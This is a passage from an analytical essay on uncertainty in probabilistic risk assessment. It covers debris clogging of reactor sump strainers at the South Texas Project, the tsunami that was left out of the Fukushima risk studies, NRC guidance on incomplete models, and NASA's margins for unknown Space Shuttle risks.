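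The core still needs water long after the peak. An hour after shutdown, the fuel produces roughly 1% of the reactor's full power. For a reactor with 3,000 MW of thermal power, that is 30 MW, enough to boil away about 13 kg of water every second. If the pumps stop and nobody restores the supply, the water level falls and the tubes heat up again.

### Thin beds, precipitates and fibre in the core

In 1996, the NRC opened Generic Safety Issue 191 to find out whether pressurised-water reactors had the same weakness. In these plants, the emergency pumps first draw clean water from a tank. When the tank runs low, they switch to water that has run over insulation, paint and metal and collected in a sump at the bottom of the containment building. The NRC's *Issue 191* reports that preliminary calculations in 2001, for 69 cases representing the US plants, showed that clogging was a credible concern.

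One might expect the largest pile of debris to cause the largest head loss. The standard formula for slow flow through a porous layer shows why it may not:

Δp = kμULS²(1 − ε)²/ε³

The pressure loss across a layer of debris depends on the water's viscosity and speed, the layer's thickness, the share of the layer that is open space, and the surface area of the solid material per unit of its volume. Suppose one layer of loose fibre is 30 mm thick and 95% open, while another is 3 mm thick but so full of fine particles that it is only 70% open. The second contains 40% less solid material, but if the other three quantities are the same, its pressure loss is nine times as large.

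This is the thin-bed effect, in which a uniform layer of fibre, usually about an eighth of an inch (3 mm) thick, is enough to catch particles that would otherwise pass through the strainer. The NRC therefore had plant operators look for breaks that could produce such a layer, as well as for the break that produces the most debris. A medium-sized break may be the worst one, and an analyst who examined only the largest would miss it.

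A thin bed can form on a small screen from very little fibre. The South Texas Project, a plant with two pressurised-water reactors, originally had sump screens of 56 square feet (5.2 m²). At a typical density for fibreglass insulation, 0.6 kg would cover that area an eighth of an inch deep. The replacement strainers, at 1,880 square feet (175 m²), would need about 21 kg. The larger area also slows the water by a factor of 34, which reduces the head loss across a given layer by the same factor.

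In 2004 and 2005, the NRC and the industry ran later tests that simulated the water in a sump after an accident, and chemical precipitates formed in it. The NRC warned that these solids could block a fibre bed and increase its head loss. It was particularly concerned about water containing both dissolved calcium and phosphate, because some plants use a phosphate compound to control the water's acidity. A precipitate lowers ε in the formula above even if no more insulation comes off the pipes. If it reduced the open share of the thin bed from 70% to 60%, the calculated pressure loss would rise by a factor of 2.8.

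The effect is hard to calculate because the water never reaches chemical equilibrium. The Nuclear Energy Agency considers the basic chemistry reasonably well understood but says that predicting precipitates from first principles can be extremely difficult. Testing one reaction at a time may exaggerate the problem, so the agency favours tests that combine the materials and conditions of a plant.

Fibre can also pass through the strainer and lodge in the fuel, where it blocks the narrow channels between the fuel rods. The NRC accepted a simple safety case from plants that could show that less than 15 grams of fibre per fuel assembly would reach the core, or 2.9 kg in a core with 193 assemblies. Every Swedish plant enlarged its strainers after Barsebäck, which made this problem worse because larger strainers let more fibre through (Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, *Fibre Clogging in Nuclear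 Power Plants*, 2020). A dense layer of debris on the strainer filters the water well but resists the flow, so designers have to trade the risk of a clogged strainer against the risk of blocked fuel.

The Nuclear Energy Agency describes chemical effects and fibre in the core as "previously poorly recognized" rather than new. Recognising them changed the uncertainty from one about completeness to one about model form, because engineers still lacked a reliable formula for head loss. Most formulas assume a few types of debris spread evenly over the strainer, and the NRC stopped accepting the formula named after it as a basis for qualifying new strainers. The Nuclear Energy Agency's report recommends testing each plant's own mixture of debris.

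### How the South Texas Project put debris into a probabilistic model

South Texas had a lot of fibrous insulation, and replacing it would have exposed workers to radiation. From 2010, its owner tried to show that the risk was small enough to leave the insulation in place. *Generic Safety Issue 191* (Billings, Kaspar and Kee, 2018) describes this effort from the owner's perspective.

A probabilistic risk assessment can give a very low chance of losing cooling when it treats pump failures as independent. If each of two pumps fails in one accident in 100, both would fail in one in 10,000 under this assumption. But the pumps draw the same water, and debris in it can stop both. If that happens in one accident in 100, the chance of losing both pumps is about 100 times higher than calculated.

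The South Texas team left the plant's risk model largely unchanged and built a separate simulation of debris. The simulation supplied the risk model with the probabilities that debris would block the strainers or the core after a break of a given size. The table shows some of what the team had to specify.

| Stage | Quantity needed | Source used |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe break | How often breaks of each size occur | Expert judgements collected by the NRC |
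| Damage to insulation | Distance over which the jet strips each material | Industry guidance; only concrete walls stop the jet |
| Movement to the sump | Share of each type of debris that arrives | Industry guidance |
| Capture by the strainer | Share caught as the layer builds up | Function fitted to full-scale tests |
| Head loss | Pressure lost through the mixed layer | Formulas fitted to earlier tests |

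None of these quantities is in the model until someone considers debris. After that, analysts can give each one a range, and a reviewer can find a mistake in it. In one revision, the South Texas Project corrected large errors in two recorded values, changing the density of one kind of insulation fibre from 15 to 2.4 pounds per cubic foot and the size of fine epoxy paint particles from 6 to 152 micrometres.

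Thermal codes also became useful again, because they could calculate the effects of a blockage once analysts had put one in the model. The team modelled all 193 fuel assemblies, simulated blockages of the flow to them, and found that one unblocked assembly let in enough water to keep the cladding below 800 °F (427 °C).

Some of the team's inputs remained in dispute. The NRC was reluctant to accept its initial assumption that chemical effects were negligible. Thirty-day tests with representative amounts of fibre and zinc supported the assumption, but the team kept an allowance for chemicals in its simulation. The results do not contradict the NRC's earlier tests, because precipitation depends on a plant's materials. In 2013, three years into the project, the team also had to add boric acid to its list of phenomena. Operators dissolve the acid in the cooling water to help control the chain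 reaction, and it might crystallise as the water boils away. Laboratory tests suggested that it would hardly affect the flow.

### From simulation to a tested limit

During the NRC's review, the owner replaced the full simulation with a simpler method called Risk over Deterministic, or RoverD, because the team had not found an adequate way to bound the uncertainty in head loss by the end of 2014. Billings and colleagues describe the testing needed to understand the physics fully as "truly vast".

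The new method relied on a strainer test that the plant had already carried out. If a break produced no more than 191.78 pounds (87 kg) of fine fibre, the amount covered by the test, it had to pass conservative calculations. If it produced more, the analysts assumed that the core would be damaged. The yearly frequency of core damage from these breaks was then

F = Σ fᵢ(dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the smallest break at location i that exceeds the tested amount, and fᵢ(dᵢ) is the frequency of breaks at least that large. Only 53 of about 628 locations could exceed it. The analysts also assumed failure for every break wider than 16 inches in a hot leg, a pipe that carries heated water out of the reactor vessel, because they could not show adequate cooling with their conservative method.

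RoverD needs no formula for head loss above the limit, and it counts some accidents that the plant would probably survive as failures. Below the limit, the strainer test includes the combined effect of everything the experimenters put in the tank, even if nobody can write an equation for it, but the result depends on what they chose to put in. They had assumed that a jet would strip fibreglass within seven pipe diameters of a break, but the accepted figure later became 17. A sphere with the larger radius has 14 times the volume, although walls and empty space reduce the difference in insulation. The test was no longer conservative on this point, and the team had to recalculate which breaks it covered. The test was pessimistic in another respect, because it included a type of insulation that causes high head losses and that the owner later removed from the plant.

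In 2011, the team first estimated the frequency of core damage from debris at about 5 in 10 million per reactor per year. Its final estimate was 1.5 in 10 million. Both are below one in a million, the threshold under which the NRC considers an increase in risk very small. Both also depend heavily on how often large pipes break, which strainer tests cannot measure. To bound that uncertainty, the team ran its calculation with all the published versions of the experts' estimates of break frequency.

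The NRC approved the analysis in July 2017, after more than 390 formal questions. Billings and colleagues estimate that keeping the insulation saved about $43 million and 176 rem of worker radiation exposure. The case for keeping it seems reasonable, but it covers only the debris effects on the team's list.

### What the regulators closed and what they left open

In the United States, the NRC finished its reviews for boiling-water reactors in 2001. In 2004, it asked every owner of a pressurised-water reactor to evaluate its sump. All committed to changing their strainers, except the owners of three plants that had recently done so. The NRC closed Generic Safety Issue 191 in July 2019 because all the affected owners had installed larger strainers.

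That closure left unresolved what debris would do inside the core. The NRC's account of the issue, which runs to 2019, lists this question as still open at more than a dozen sites, some of them due to shut down. The sites' owners were seeking approval for higher fibre limits or using risk analyses like the one at South Texas.

Other countries handled the issue differently because their plants contain different insulation. By 2013, some members of the Nuclear Energy Agency considered the issue closed, although the agency expected research to continue. The agency's *Reactor Core and Containment Cooling Systems* records a follow-up workshop in 2021 that drew 188 experts.

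The NRC had also considered the issue resolved in 1985. The 2019 decision has much better support, with far larger strainers and many more tests. But engineers who relied on the 1985 decision would have had no warning of thin beds or chemical precipitates, so it makes sense to keep measures that work whatever the debris contains, such as pressure monitors and procedures for restoring a blocked water supply.

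### The reply that long-term cooling is a separate requirement

A defender of the temperature calculation can object that debris on the strainers was outside its scope. US rules set separate criteria for emergency cooling, including a limit on peak cladding temperature and a requirement that the plant keep removing heat for as long as the fuel needs it. A 95/95 limit addresses the temperature criterion. Unlike the missing scenarios in the Fukushima case, this accident was on the analysts' list, and a different analysis dealt with its later hours.

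This is a good defence of the people who made the temperature calculation, since the peak comes before the strainers clog and debris would not have changed their answer. But the objection to treating the limit as a measure of the plant's safety remains, because the error was in the separate analysis, which at Barsebäck had produced the ten-hour figure.

The legal separation is also less clear than the reply suggests. One rule requires owners to calculate emergency cooling performance for breaks of different sizes, locations and "other properties". In *STP Nuclear Operating Company; South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2* (2017), NRC staff interpret "other properties" as requiring owners to consider debris. South Texas needed an exemption from that rule and from several general design criteria to use its risk analysis.

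The two requirements are also physically connected. If an owner uses a lower calculated peak temperature to justify raising the reactor's power by 10%, the fuel also produces about 10% more heat after shutdown. If the strainers clog, the remaining water boils away faster, and the operators have less time to clear them.

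## The Fukushima tsunami and the treatment of missing scenarios in nuclear risk studies

The owner of Barsebäck had listed strainer clogging as a hazard but misjudged how fast it would happen. Fukushima Daiichi was a plant with six boiling-water reactors on Japan's Pacific coast. Almost three years before the accident there, its operator, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could flood the site. TEPCO did not act on the result, and the plant's risk studies did not include such a flood. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and electrical rooms, and three reactor cores melted. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the causes, calls it the worst accident at a nuclear power plant since Chernobyl.

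### The heights TEPCO had calculated

The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the local port's reference level. The table gives the tsunami heights reported in the official investigations, measured from the same level.

| Date | Basis | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest water recorded at a nearby port, after the 1960 Chile earthquake | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) | 5.7 m |
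| 2008 | Trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima | up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | JSCE method with newer data | 6.1 m |
| 11 March 2011 | Flood around Units 1 to 4 | 11.5 to 15.5 m |

The JSCE method started from earthquakes in the historical record and varied their details. The record contained no great tsunami from the sea off Fukushima, so the method placed none there. In 2002, however, the Japanese government's Earthquake Headquarters published the opinion that an earthquake capable of causing one could happen anywhere along the trench off the country's north-east coast. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers took the source of a disastrous tsunami that had struck further north in 1896, moved it south in their calculations and obtained a tsunami height of 15.7 metres.

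TEPCO describes this as a trial calculation to help decide how to handle the Headquarters' opinion. It also mentions contrary evidence from 2007 and 2008, when it checked tsunami estimates based on work by Fukushima and Ibaraki prefectures and found that neither exceeded its own evaluation height. TEPCO had also submitted a probabilistic tsunami analysis in 2006 that used its Fukushima sites as an example, but only to try out a method still under development.

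TEPCO's managers asked the JSCE to study the question further and left the plant as it was. The company told the regulator, NISA, about the 15.7-metre result on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

### Unknown, or known and left out?

The flood was left out of the risk analysis even though it was a known possibility. TEPCO had a calculated tsunami height well above the ground level of the site. Japan's parliamentary commission of inquiry found in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity.

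TEPCO's defenders can point out that nobody had predicted the actual earthquake, which had a magnitude of 9 and broke several sections of the fault at once. The trial calculation assumed a much smaller earthquake. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, partly because the judges doubted that the Headquarters' opinion was reliable enough to require the company to shut the plant. An appeal court upheld the acquittals in 2023.

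This is a reasonable argument about criminal guilt, but a risk study doesn't need to identify the right earthquake. The generators fail in the same way whichever fault produced the wave, so the scenario that mattered was seawater above 10 metres. A doubtful forecast is a reason to give that scenario a low or uncertain frequency, but leaving it out of the risk study gave it a frequency of zero.

The IAEA's wording is less clear. In the passage quoted by International Business Times, the agency blames insufficient consideration of rare, high-consequence external events "which remained undetected", which makes the flood sound like an unknown unknown. But in the same passage the agency reports that TEPCO took no interim measures in response to its increased estimates, and that NISA did not require it to act promptly. The agency attributes the lack of attention partly to a decades-long assumption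 in Japan that the plants' technical design was robust enough. The plant lacked protection for its emergency diesel generators and battery rooms, according to a Japan Times report republished by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities.

Flooding is a particularly bad scenario to omit because the damage does not grow gradually with the height of the water. Equipment that stays dry at 9.9 metres can fail all at once when the water comes over the edge, a pattern that engineers call a cliff-edge effect. Suppose a study of equipment failures inside a plant gives a core-damage frequency of one in a million per year, with an uncertainty band from one in 10 million to one in 100,000. If a flood tops the site once in 1,000 years and damages the core half the time, it adds 1 in 2,000 per year, which is 50 times the upper edge of the band. (These numbers are invented, but a 1,000-year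 interval was plausible, because geologists had traced deposits from a great tsunami in the year 869 on the same coast.)

### Screening and bounding a known omission

The NRC has a procedure for known omissions of this kind. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855, Revision 1; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) describes how a US plant owner should treat parameter, model and completeness uncertainty when asking the NRC to approve a change based on a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The NRC first issued NUREG-1855 in 2009, and its page for Revision 1, the current version, carries no notice of a replacement.

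The owner starts by comparing what the PRA contains with what the decision requires. If something is missing, the owner can add it to the PRA, narrow the request so that the missing part no longer matters, or show that the omission is insignificant. Analysts first try to show this with a qualitative argument. For example, they can leave avalanches out of the PRA for a plant in the middle of a desert because none can occur there.

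If there is no such argument, analysts estimate the missing risk pessimistically. Drouin and colleagues distinguish a bounding analysis, which uses the worst credible outcome and an upper limit on its likelihood, from a conservative analysis, which is pessimistic but may not assume the worst case. For a fire, a bounding analysis would use the highest frequency for the room, assume that the fire destroys everything in it, and ignore any effect of the sprinklers. Analysts can then drop a hazard if, for example, its frequency is at least 100 times lower than that of another hazard with equal or worse consequences. They also have to consider the combined risk of all the hazards they have dropped. If the pessimistic estimate is too high, they can refine it in stages until it is realistic.

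For Fukushima, the simplest bounding analysis would have assumed that any tsunami above 10 metres damages the core, so the contribution to core damage would equal the frequency of such tsunamis. If a coast has a complete record of T years without one, the 95% upper limit on the frequency is about 3/T per year. A 400-year record gives 1 in 130 per year and a 1,000-year record gives 1 in 330. Showing that the frequency was below one in a million per year would take a 3-million-year record, so analysts could not have excluded the flood on historical evidence alone. They would have had to protect the plant, or make a case from geology and have it reviewed.

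Under another rule in the guidance, analysts may not drop a hazard merely because the plant meets its design basis, the set of conditions its designers had to allow for. This rule would have helped, because a 6.1-metre design tsunami would not have justified leaving out a larger one.

But a bounding analysis has to cover only credible outcomes, which Drouin and colleagues define as those that relevant experts can believe and that have a sound technical basis. Experts disagreed about whether the 15.7-metre wave was credible. An owner who did not find the Headquarters' opinion credible could have followed the procedure and bounded the risk with a smaller tsunami. The procedure would still have been an improvement, because the owner would have had to write down the reason for rejecting the larger wave and defend it to a reviewer.

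### Propagating parameters and switching models

When analysts sample the failure rates in a PRA, they have to be careful with components that take their rate from the same data. Let λ be the failure probability of each of two identical pumps, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If analysts draw a separate value for each pump, the mean probability that both fail is μ². But if the data underestimate one pump, they underestimate the other too, so analysts should use the same draw for both:

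E[λ²] = μ² + σ²

Suppose λ has a log-normal distribution with a mean of 1 in 1,000 and a 95th percentile ten times its median. Drawing λ separately for each pump gives a mean probability of one in a million for losing both. Using the same draw for both pumps raises that mean to 7.1 in a million. Drouin and colleagues call this dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation. It matters because many NRC limits apply to the mean.

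Analysts usually treat model uncertainty with sensitivity cases, in which they change an assumption and recalculate. They list the debatable assumptions in the PRA, select those relevant to the decision, and test whether a credible alternative to each would move the result past the NRC's limit. If one would, the assumption is a "key" uncertainty, and the owner must address it by refining the analysis, changing the request or adding protective measures. Analysts can also weight the rival models, as Draper proposed, but Drouin and colleagues say this is not typical.

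Reinert (2005), in *Including model uncertainty in risk-informed decision-making*, ran such a test on a change that a plant owner had already submitted. He looked for events that would greatly raise the calculated risk if they were certain to occur, and found 20 that could matter to the decision. For four of them, he found important model uncertainties in the literature. The probabilities of three of those four would have had to be 100 to 10,000 times higher to affect the decision.

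This is useful because the owner needs to know only whether the probability could plausibly be that far wrong, not its correct value. But Reinert's method changes only the probabilities of events already in the model. He notes that it is unsuitable for uncertainties that alter the model's structure, and it could not have revealed that a tsunami was missing from the model.

The guidance also lets analysts avoid testing alternatives by adopting a consensus model. Such a model must have a published basis, expert review and wide adoption by the relevant organisations. For a US licensing decision, the NRC must also have used or accepted it for that purpose. This saves effort on settled questions. But Japanese utilities widely used the JSCE's published tsunami method, so it would probably have met the general definition. An analyst who accepted it as a consensus model would not have had to run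 the calculation that gave 15.7 metres. A safer rule would require testing at least one alternative wherever a cliff edge lies just outside the consensus model's range.

### Protection against scenarios nobody has listed

For failure mechanisms that nobody knows about, the NRC relies on defence in depth (several independent layers of protection), safety margins and performance monitoring.

Fukushima shows how differently safety margins, backup equipment and monitoring can work. The main buildings stood 3.9 metres above the 6.1-metre design tsunami, but the flood exceeded even that margin. The water disabled nearly all of the plant's emergency generators because most were in basements and depended on seawater pumps at the shore. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working and supplied both Unit 5 and Unit 6, whose cores survived. Backup equipment in a different place and with a different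 kind of cooling can help even if nobody has predicted the flood. Monitoring is good at revealing a pump that fails more often than expected, but forty years of normal operation provide very little evidence about an event that happens once in 1,000 years.

The NRC's reviewers ask for more justification when the calculated risk is close to a limit than when it is far below. This is a sensible way to divide their time if the PRA includes the main risks. But if the calculated risk is low because the PRA omits a large hazard, the plant gets too little scrutiny. The reviewers also check whether the PRA's scope is adequate for the decision, and the quality of that check matters most for the plants with the lowest calculated risk.

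### How large is model uncertainty?

The harm in leaving model uncertainty out of the band depends on how large it is compared with parameter uncertainty. El-Shanawany writes in *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, a paper for the nuclear risk conference PSAM 12, that earlier case studies found model uncertainty to be orders of magnitude larger. The studies concerned success criteria, the minimum performance a safety system needs to do its job, such as one working pump out of three.

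The evidence for this is weak. El-Shanawany cites two studies in a single sentence and gives no figures from them. One is an article by Reinert and his supervisor with the same title as Reinert's thesis. In the thesis, the method does not suit success criteria, and the decision was fairly insensitive to the uncertainties tested. The claim therefore seems to rest mainly on the other study, a 2002 conference paper by Knudsen and Curtis.

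An invented example shows how a difference of that size could arise. A system has three pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others. If the system needs only one pump, it fails only if all three fail, which has a probability of one in a million. If it needs two, it fails if at least two pumps fail, which has a probability of 298 in a million. Changing the requirement from one pump to two therefore raises the system's failure probability by a factor of about 300, while doubling every pump's failure probability raises it by a factor of eight at most.

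But real pumps can also fail together, for example if debris blocks their shared water supply. If a common cause disables all three 1 time in 1,000, the system's failure probability is about 1.0 in 1,000 when it needs one pump and 1.3 in 1,000 when it needs two, so the criterion now makes a difference of only 30%. Whether model uncertainty dominates depends on what else is in the model, so a ratio from one case study should not be applied to others.

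El-Shanawany's own calculation concerns a British type of gas-cooled reactor in which operators inject nitrogen to keep the reactor shut down if some control rods fail to drop. They must do this before xenon, which absorbs neutrons, decays enough for the chain reaction to restart. Risk studies assume the shortest possible time, 3 hours in the example, and El-Shanawany gives the operators a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to act in time. When he replaces the 3 hours with a distribution from 3 to 24 hours, the mean failure probability falls modestly, to 0.65 in 1,000.

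In his model, this lowers the failure probability of the whole system by about 17%, and a faulty valve replaces the operators as the largest contributor. His results table uses 0.44 in 1,000 for the operators, which does not match his calculated mean, but the valve ranks first with either value. The valve's failure probability is a parameter, and the range he assumes for it spans a factor of four. The example is therefore better evidence that pessimistic assumptions distort priorities than that model uncertainty is large.

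*Incorporating Success Criteria Uncertainty Into PSA* (El-Shanawany, 2012) shows that the distortion remains even when analysts are equally pessimistic about everything. In realistic estimates, a single failure contributes 91% of the risk and a combination of two failures contributes 9%. If analysts use the 95th percentile for every probability, the combination's share rises to 27%, because they multiply two pessimistic numbers. At the 99th percentile it reaches 50%. An owner who used the pessimistic model to set priorities could spend too much on the combination.

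He proposes building alternative fault trees and weighting them, for instance 95% for one success criterion and 5% for another. In the example with three independent pumps, that would raise the failure probability from 1 in a million to about 16 in a million. Doing this for every branch would make the model unmanageable, so he recommends selecting the important uncertainties first. *Resolution of T/H Uncertainty Issues for AP600 Passive System Reliability* (1996), written for a reactor design that cools itself without pumps, makes such a selection by looking for accidents that are both significant for risk and close to failing the success criterion.

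Analysts derive success criteria in different ways. Dennis, Campbell and Helton (2018) report in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* that the NRC's models largely take their criteria from industry PRAs, some of which used pessimistic design calculations and others realistic ones.

A year after Fukushima, the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) held a workshop on uncertainty in nuclear risk studies. Their draft report, *Workshop on the Treatment of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Uncertainties* (2012), lists 133 issues and discusses 78 in detail. Models account for 54 of the 78, the level of detail for 14, completeness for 6 and parameters for only 4. These proportions are biased because the organisers had asked speakers about model uncertainty, and a count of issues does not measure their size. The low number for completeness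 is also unsurprising, since experts can list only the omissions they know about. The workshop covered fires, earthquakes, shutdown periods and the behaviour of a reactor after core damage, but had no session on external flooding.

### Comparing calculated frequencies with the historical record

Critics argue that the accident record shows how much nuclear risk studies leave out. Ramana (2011), in *Beyond Our Imagination*, wrote that severe accidents had happened much more often than the models predicted. He argued that the method deals poorly with single events that disable several safety systems, and that designers cannot foresee every way a complex system can fail.

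By March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Five had suffered well-known core melts: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is one per 2,900 reactor-years. Calculated core-melt frequencies for older plants are typically between one per 10,000 and one per 100,000 reactor-years, and those for new designs are lower.

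The same tsunami caused all three Fukushima reactors to melt down, so counting them as one accident is fairer. Defenders also object to including Chernobyl, whose reactor type had an unstable design and lacked a Western-style containment building. The table shows how likely the record would be under two assumed average accident frequencies. The calculation treats accidents as independent and keeps all 14,500 reactor-years.

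| Accidents counted | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the average is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 4,800 | 18% | 0.05% |
| Two (without Chernobyl) | 1 in 7,250 | 43% | 1% |

The record is compatible with an average of 1 in 10,000 and hard to reconcile with 1 in 100,000, even if Chernobyl is excluded. It looks somewhat worse than it should because the count stops just after an accident. The world total has since passed 20,000 reactor-years with no further core melt, which lowers the rate for three accidents to less than 1 in 6,600.

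The objection that the record pools unlike reactors is stronger when the question is about one plant. If 5% of reactors had a frequency of 1 in 500 and the rest had a frequency of 1 in a million, the average would be about 1 in 10,000, even though 1 in a million would be right for most plants. So the record cannot refute the estimate for a particular plant. But an owner would still need to know that their plant was not in the 5%. A low estimate doesn't show this, because a PRA that omits the decisive hazard would give a low figure for those plants too.

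Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, used a larger set of events, ranked partly by cost. They found that accidents costing more than $20 million had become less frequent, especially after Chernobyl, and estimated the current rate at about 0.003 per reactor per year. But Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

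If that rate is constant and spread over 400 reactors, it comes to between 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 87,000 per reactor-year. These figures concern cost, so they cannot be compared directly with core-damage frequencies. Wheatley and colleagues also excluded any safety improvements made in response to Fukushima, because it was too early to measure them.

Defenders of the industry consider those improvements decisive. Operators changed their training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and many plants added flood protection and portable generators after Fukushima. These changes surely reduced the risk, and a count that includes the 1979 accident overstates the danger from a plant that has made them. But if analysts drop each accident once engineers have fixed its cause, the count will always be zero. The three accidents began in quite different ways, and analysts cannot tell from past repairs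 how many other causes remain.

Another defence is that a PRA is mainly a tool for finding weaknesses, so its total risk estimate matters less than what contributes to it. Ferrante (2026), in *Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making*, counts the ability to analyse uncertainty as a benefit of PRA, since the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone acknowledges it. This is a good reason to keep doing PRAs, but it does not justify using the total to show that a plant meets a numerical limit.

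Counting only the period since Chernobyl leaves one accident in roughly 16,000 reactor-years. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year, which includes almost every figure in the dispute. The world's 400 or so reactors would have to run for about 750 years without a core melt to show from experience alone that the average rate is below 1 in 100,000.

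## The Space Shuttle and NASA's margin for unknown and underappreciated risks

The Space Shuttle allows a closer comparison of calculated and actual risk than the pooled record of the world's reactors. NASA flew one basic design 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles with their crews. When flights began, managers thought the chance of such a loss was 1 in 100,000, according to the space history website collectSPACE. A later internal NASA study put it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights.

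### The early estimates

The Shuttle's designers made little use of calculated probabilities. *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* recounts that the Apollo programme had tried mathematical risk analysis and dropped it because the results were unacceptably pessimistic. NASA relied mainly on listing the ways each part could fail and ranking them by their worst consequence, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes. A part whose failure could kill the crew went into the top class, but the ranking included no estimate of how often the part would fail.

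Engineers put the shuttle's risk at about 1 in 100. In 1982 a consultancy, J. H. Wiggins Co., used engineering judgement to estimate it at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later the analyst R. K. Weatherwax relied more on failure data and got about 1 in 35. A shuttle operations director told the Los Angeles Times that NASA's own figure before the Challenger accident was 1 in 10,000 (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*).

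Challenger was lost on the Shuttle program's 25th flight. The table shows the probability of at least one loss in 25 flights under each estimate, if the risk per flight stayed constant.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of a loss within 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| NASA before Challenger | 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 52% |
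| Retrospective, first flight | 1 in 12 | 89% |

One accident makes the first two figures very hard to believe, but it is too little evidence to distinguish among the other three. Weatherwax came closest to the retrospective figure. He did not need to know what would cause either accident, because he used the failure rate of comparable systems, which includes failures from causes that nobody has listed.

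### How NASA recalculated the risk

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, started with the Shuttle's PRA as it stood after 30 years of flights, changed it to match the vehicle's design at earlier milestones, and calculated the risk at each one. The published risk for the first flight is 1 in 12, slightly lower than the figure in the press report.

The calculated risk fell almost tenfold over the whole programme, but it fell in steps and sometimes rose. It did not fall much during the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed the main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%, and better protection of the booster nose cap cut the remaining risk by 53%. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank, in response to a workplace-safety directive. More debris then struck the vehicle, and the risk rose by about 80%. Adding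 vent holes to the foam more than reversed that increase.

These percentages imply a risk of roughly 1 in 35 in the mid-1990s. NASA's first in-house PRA, in 1995, had given 1 in 131. It covered the propulsion system and only three orbiter systems, so known omissions account for part of the gap.

Both accidents resulted from known hazards, not unknown unknowns. In 1986, hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of Challenger's boosters and burned into the external tank. In 2003, hot gas entered Columbia's wing during re-entry through a hole made by foam from the tank. Engineers knew before each accident that cold could make the seals fail and that foam could damage the orbiter. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett call such risks underappreciated in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. Earlier successes had made people overconfident. Nobody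 had adequately validated the models of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions, so model-form error contributed to the underestimate of the foam risk.

### What hindsight adds to the comparison

To separate known from underappreciated risk, Benjamin took Hamlin's list of accident scenarios for the first flight and replaced the probabilities of debris strikes and booster failure with the much lower values estimated for the mature vehicle. The total risk fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. The lower figure represents what a full PRA would have given if analysts had underestimated those two causes.

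Nobody calculated that figure in 1981, and every other scenario in the edited model still reflects 30 years of experience that analysts then lacked. They might have missed more than two causes, or rated these two higher than Benjamin assumed. The ratio between the two totals reflects only the risk that the two accidents revealed. Both totals omit any cause that never produced an accident or a warning in 135 flights.

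The retrospective figure could also be too high. If the odds were 1 in 9 for nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16, as collectSPACE reports, NASA should have expected 2.6 losses up to and including Challenger, but it had one. The chance of one loss or none under those odds is about 25%, so the record is compatible with the study but does not strongly support it.

### Deriving a multiple from earlier rockets

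NASA requires reserves for mass and cost because designs tend to get heavier and more expensive. Benjamin and colleagues argue that calculated accident probabilities need a reserve too. Omitting one amounts to assuming that unknown and underappreciated risks are small compared with the known ones. This reserve has an explicit size, expressed as a probability, unlike a pessimistic assumption kept in a reactor calculation.

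Their multiple, K, is the total probability of loss before the first flight divided by the probability from known causes. If T is the highest total risk that NASA will tolerate at first flight, the calculated risk may be no higher than

P = T / K

To estimate K, they examined 19 families of launch rockets that entered service between 1957 and 1999. About 28% of early launches (the first five of each family) failed to reach orbit, compared with 7% of all launches. They attribute most of the difference to engineers finding and removing causes of failure that had been missed, and a smaller part, around a factor of two, to ordinary improvements.

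For three rocket families, they looked more closely at how the failure rate fell. K was about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which were developed under extreme time pressure. It was about 3 for the American Atlas and about 1 for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket. The edited Shuttle model gave a K of 5 just before the Challenger flight.

They also used evidence from outside spaceflight. The nuclear accident rate was four to ten times the prediction of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 PRA of US reactors. Data on military equipment suggested a factor of about 3.

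NASA (2014) included the resulting guidelines in the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*.

| K | Conditions | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with risk levelled off | All four systems when mature |
| About 2 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, familiar technology | Delta |
| About 3 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management, new technology or tightly linked systems | Atlas |
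| About 3 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety first and inclusive management | Shuttle, if the reforms made after Columbia had been in place |
| About 5 | Significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management, new technology or tightly linked systems | Shuttle as flown |
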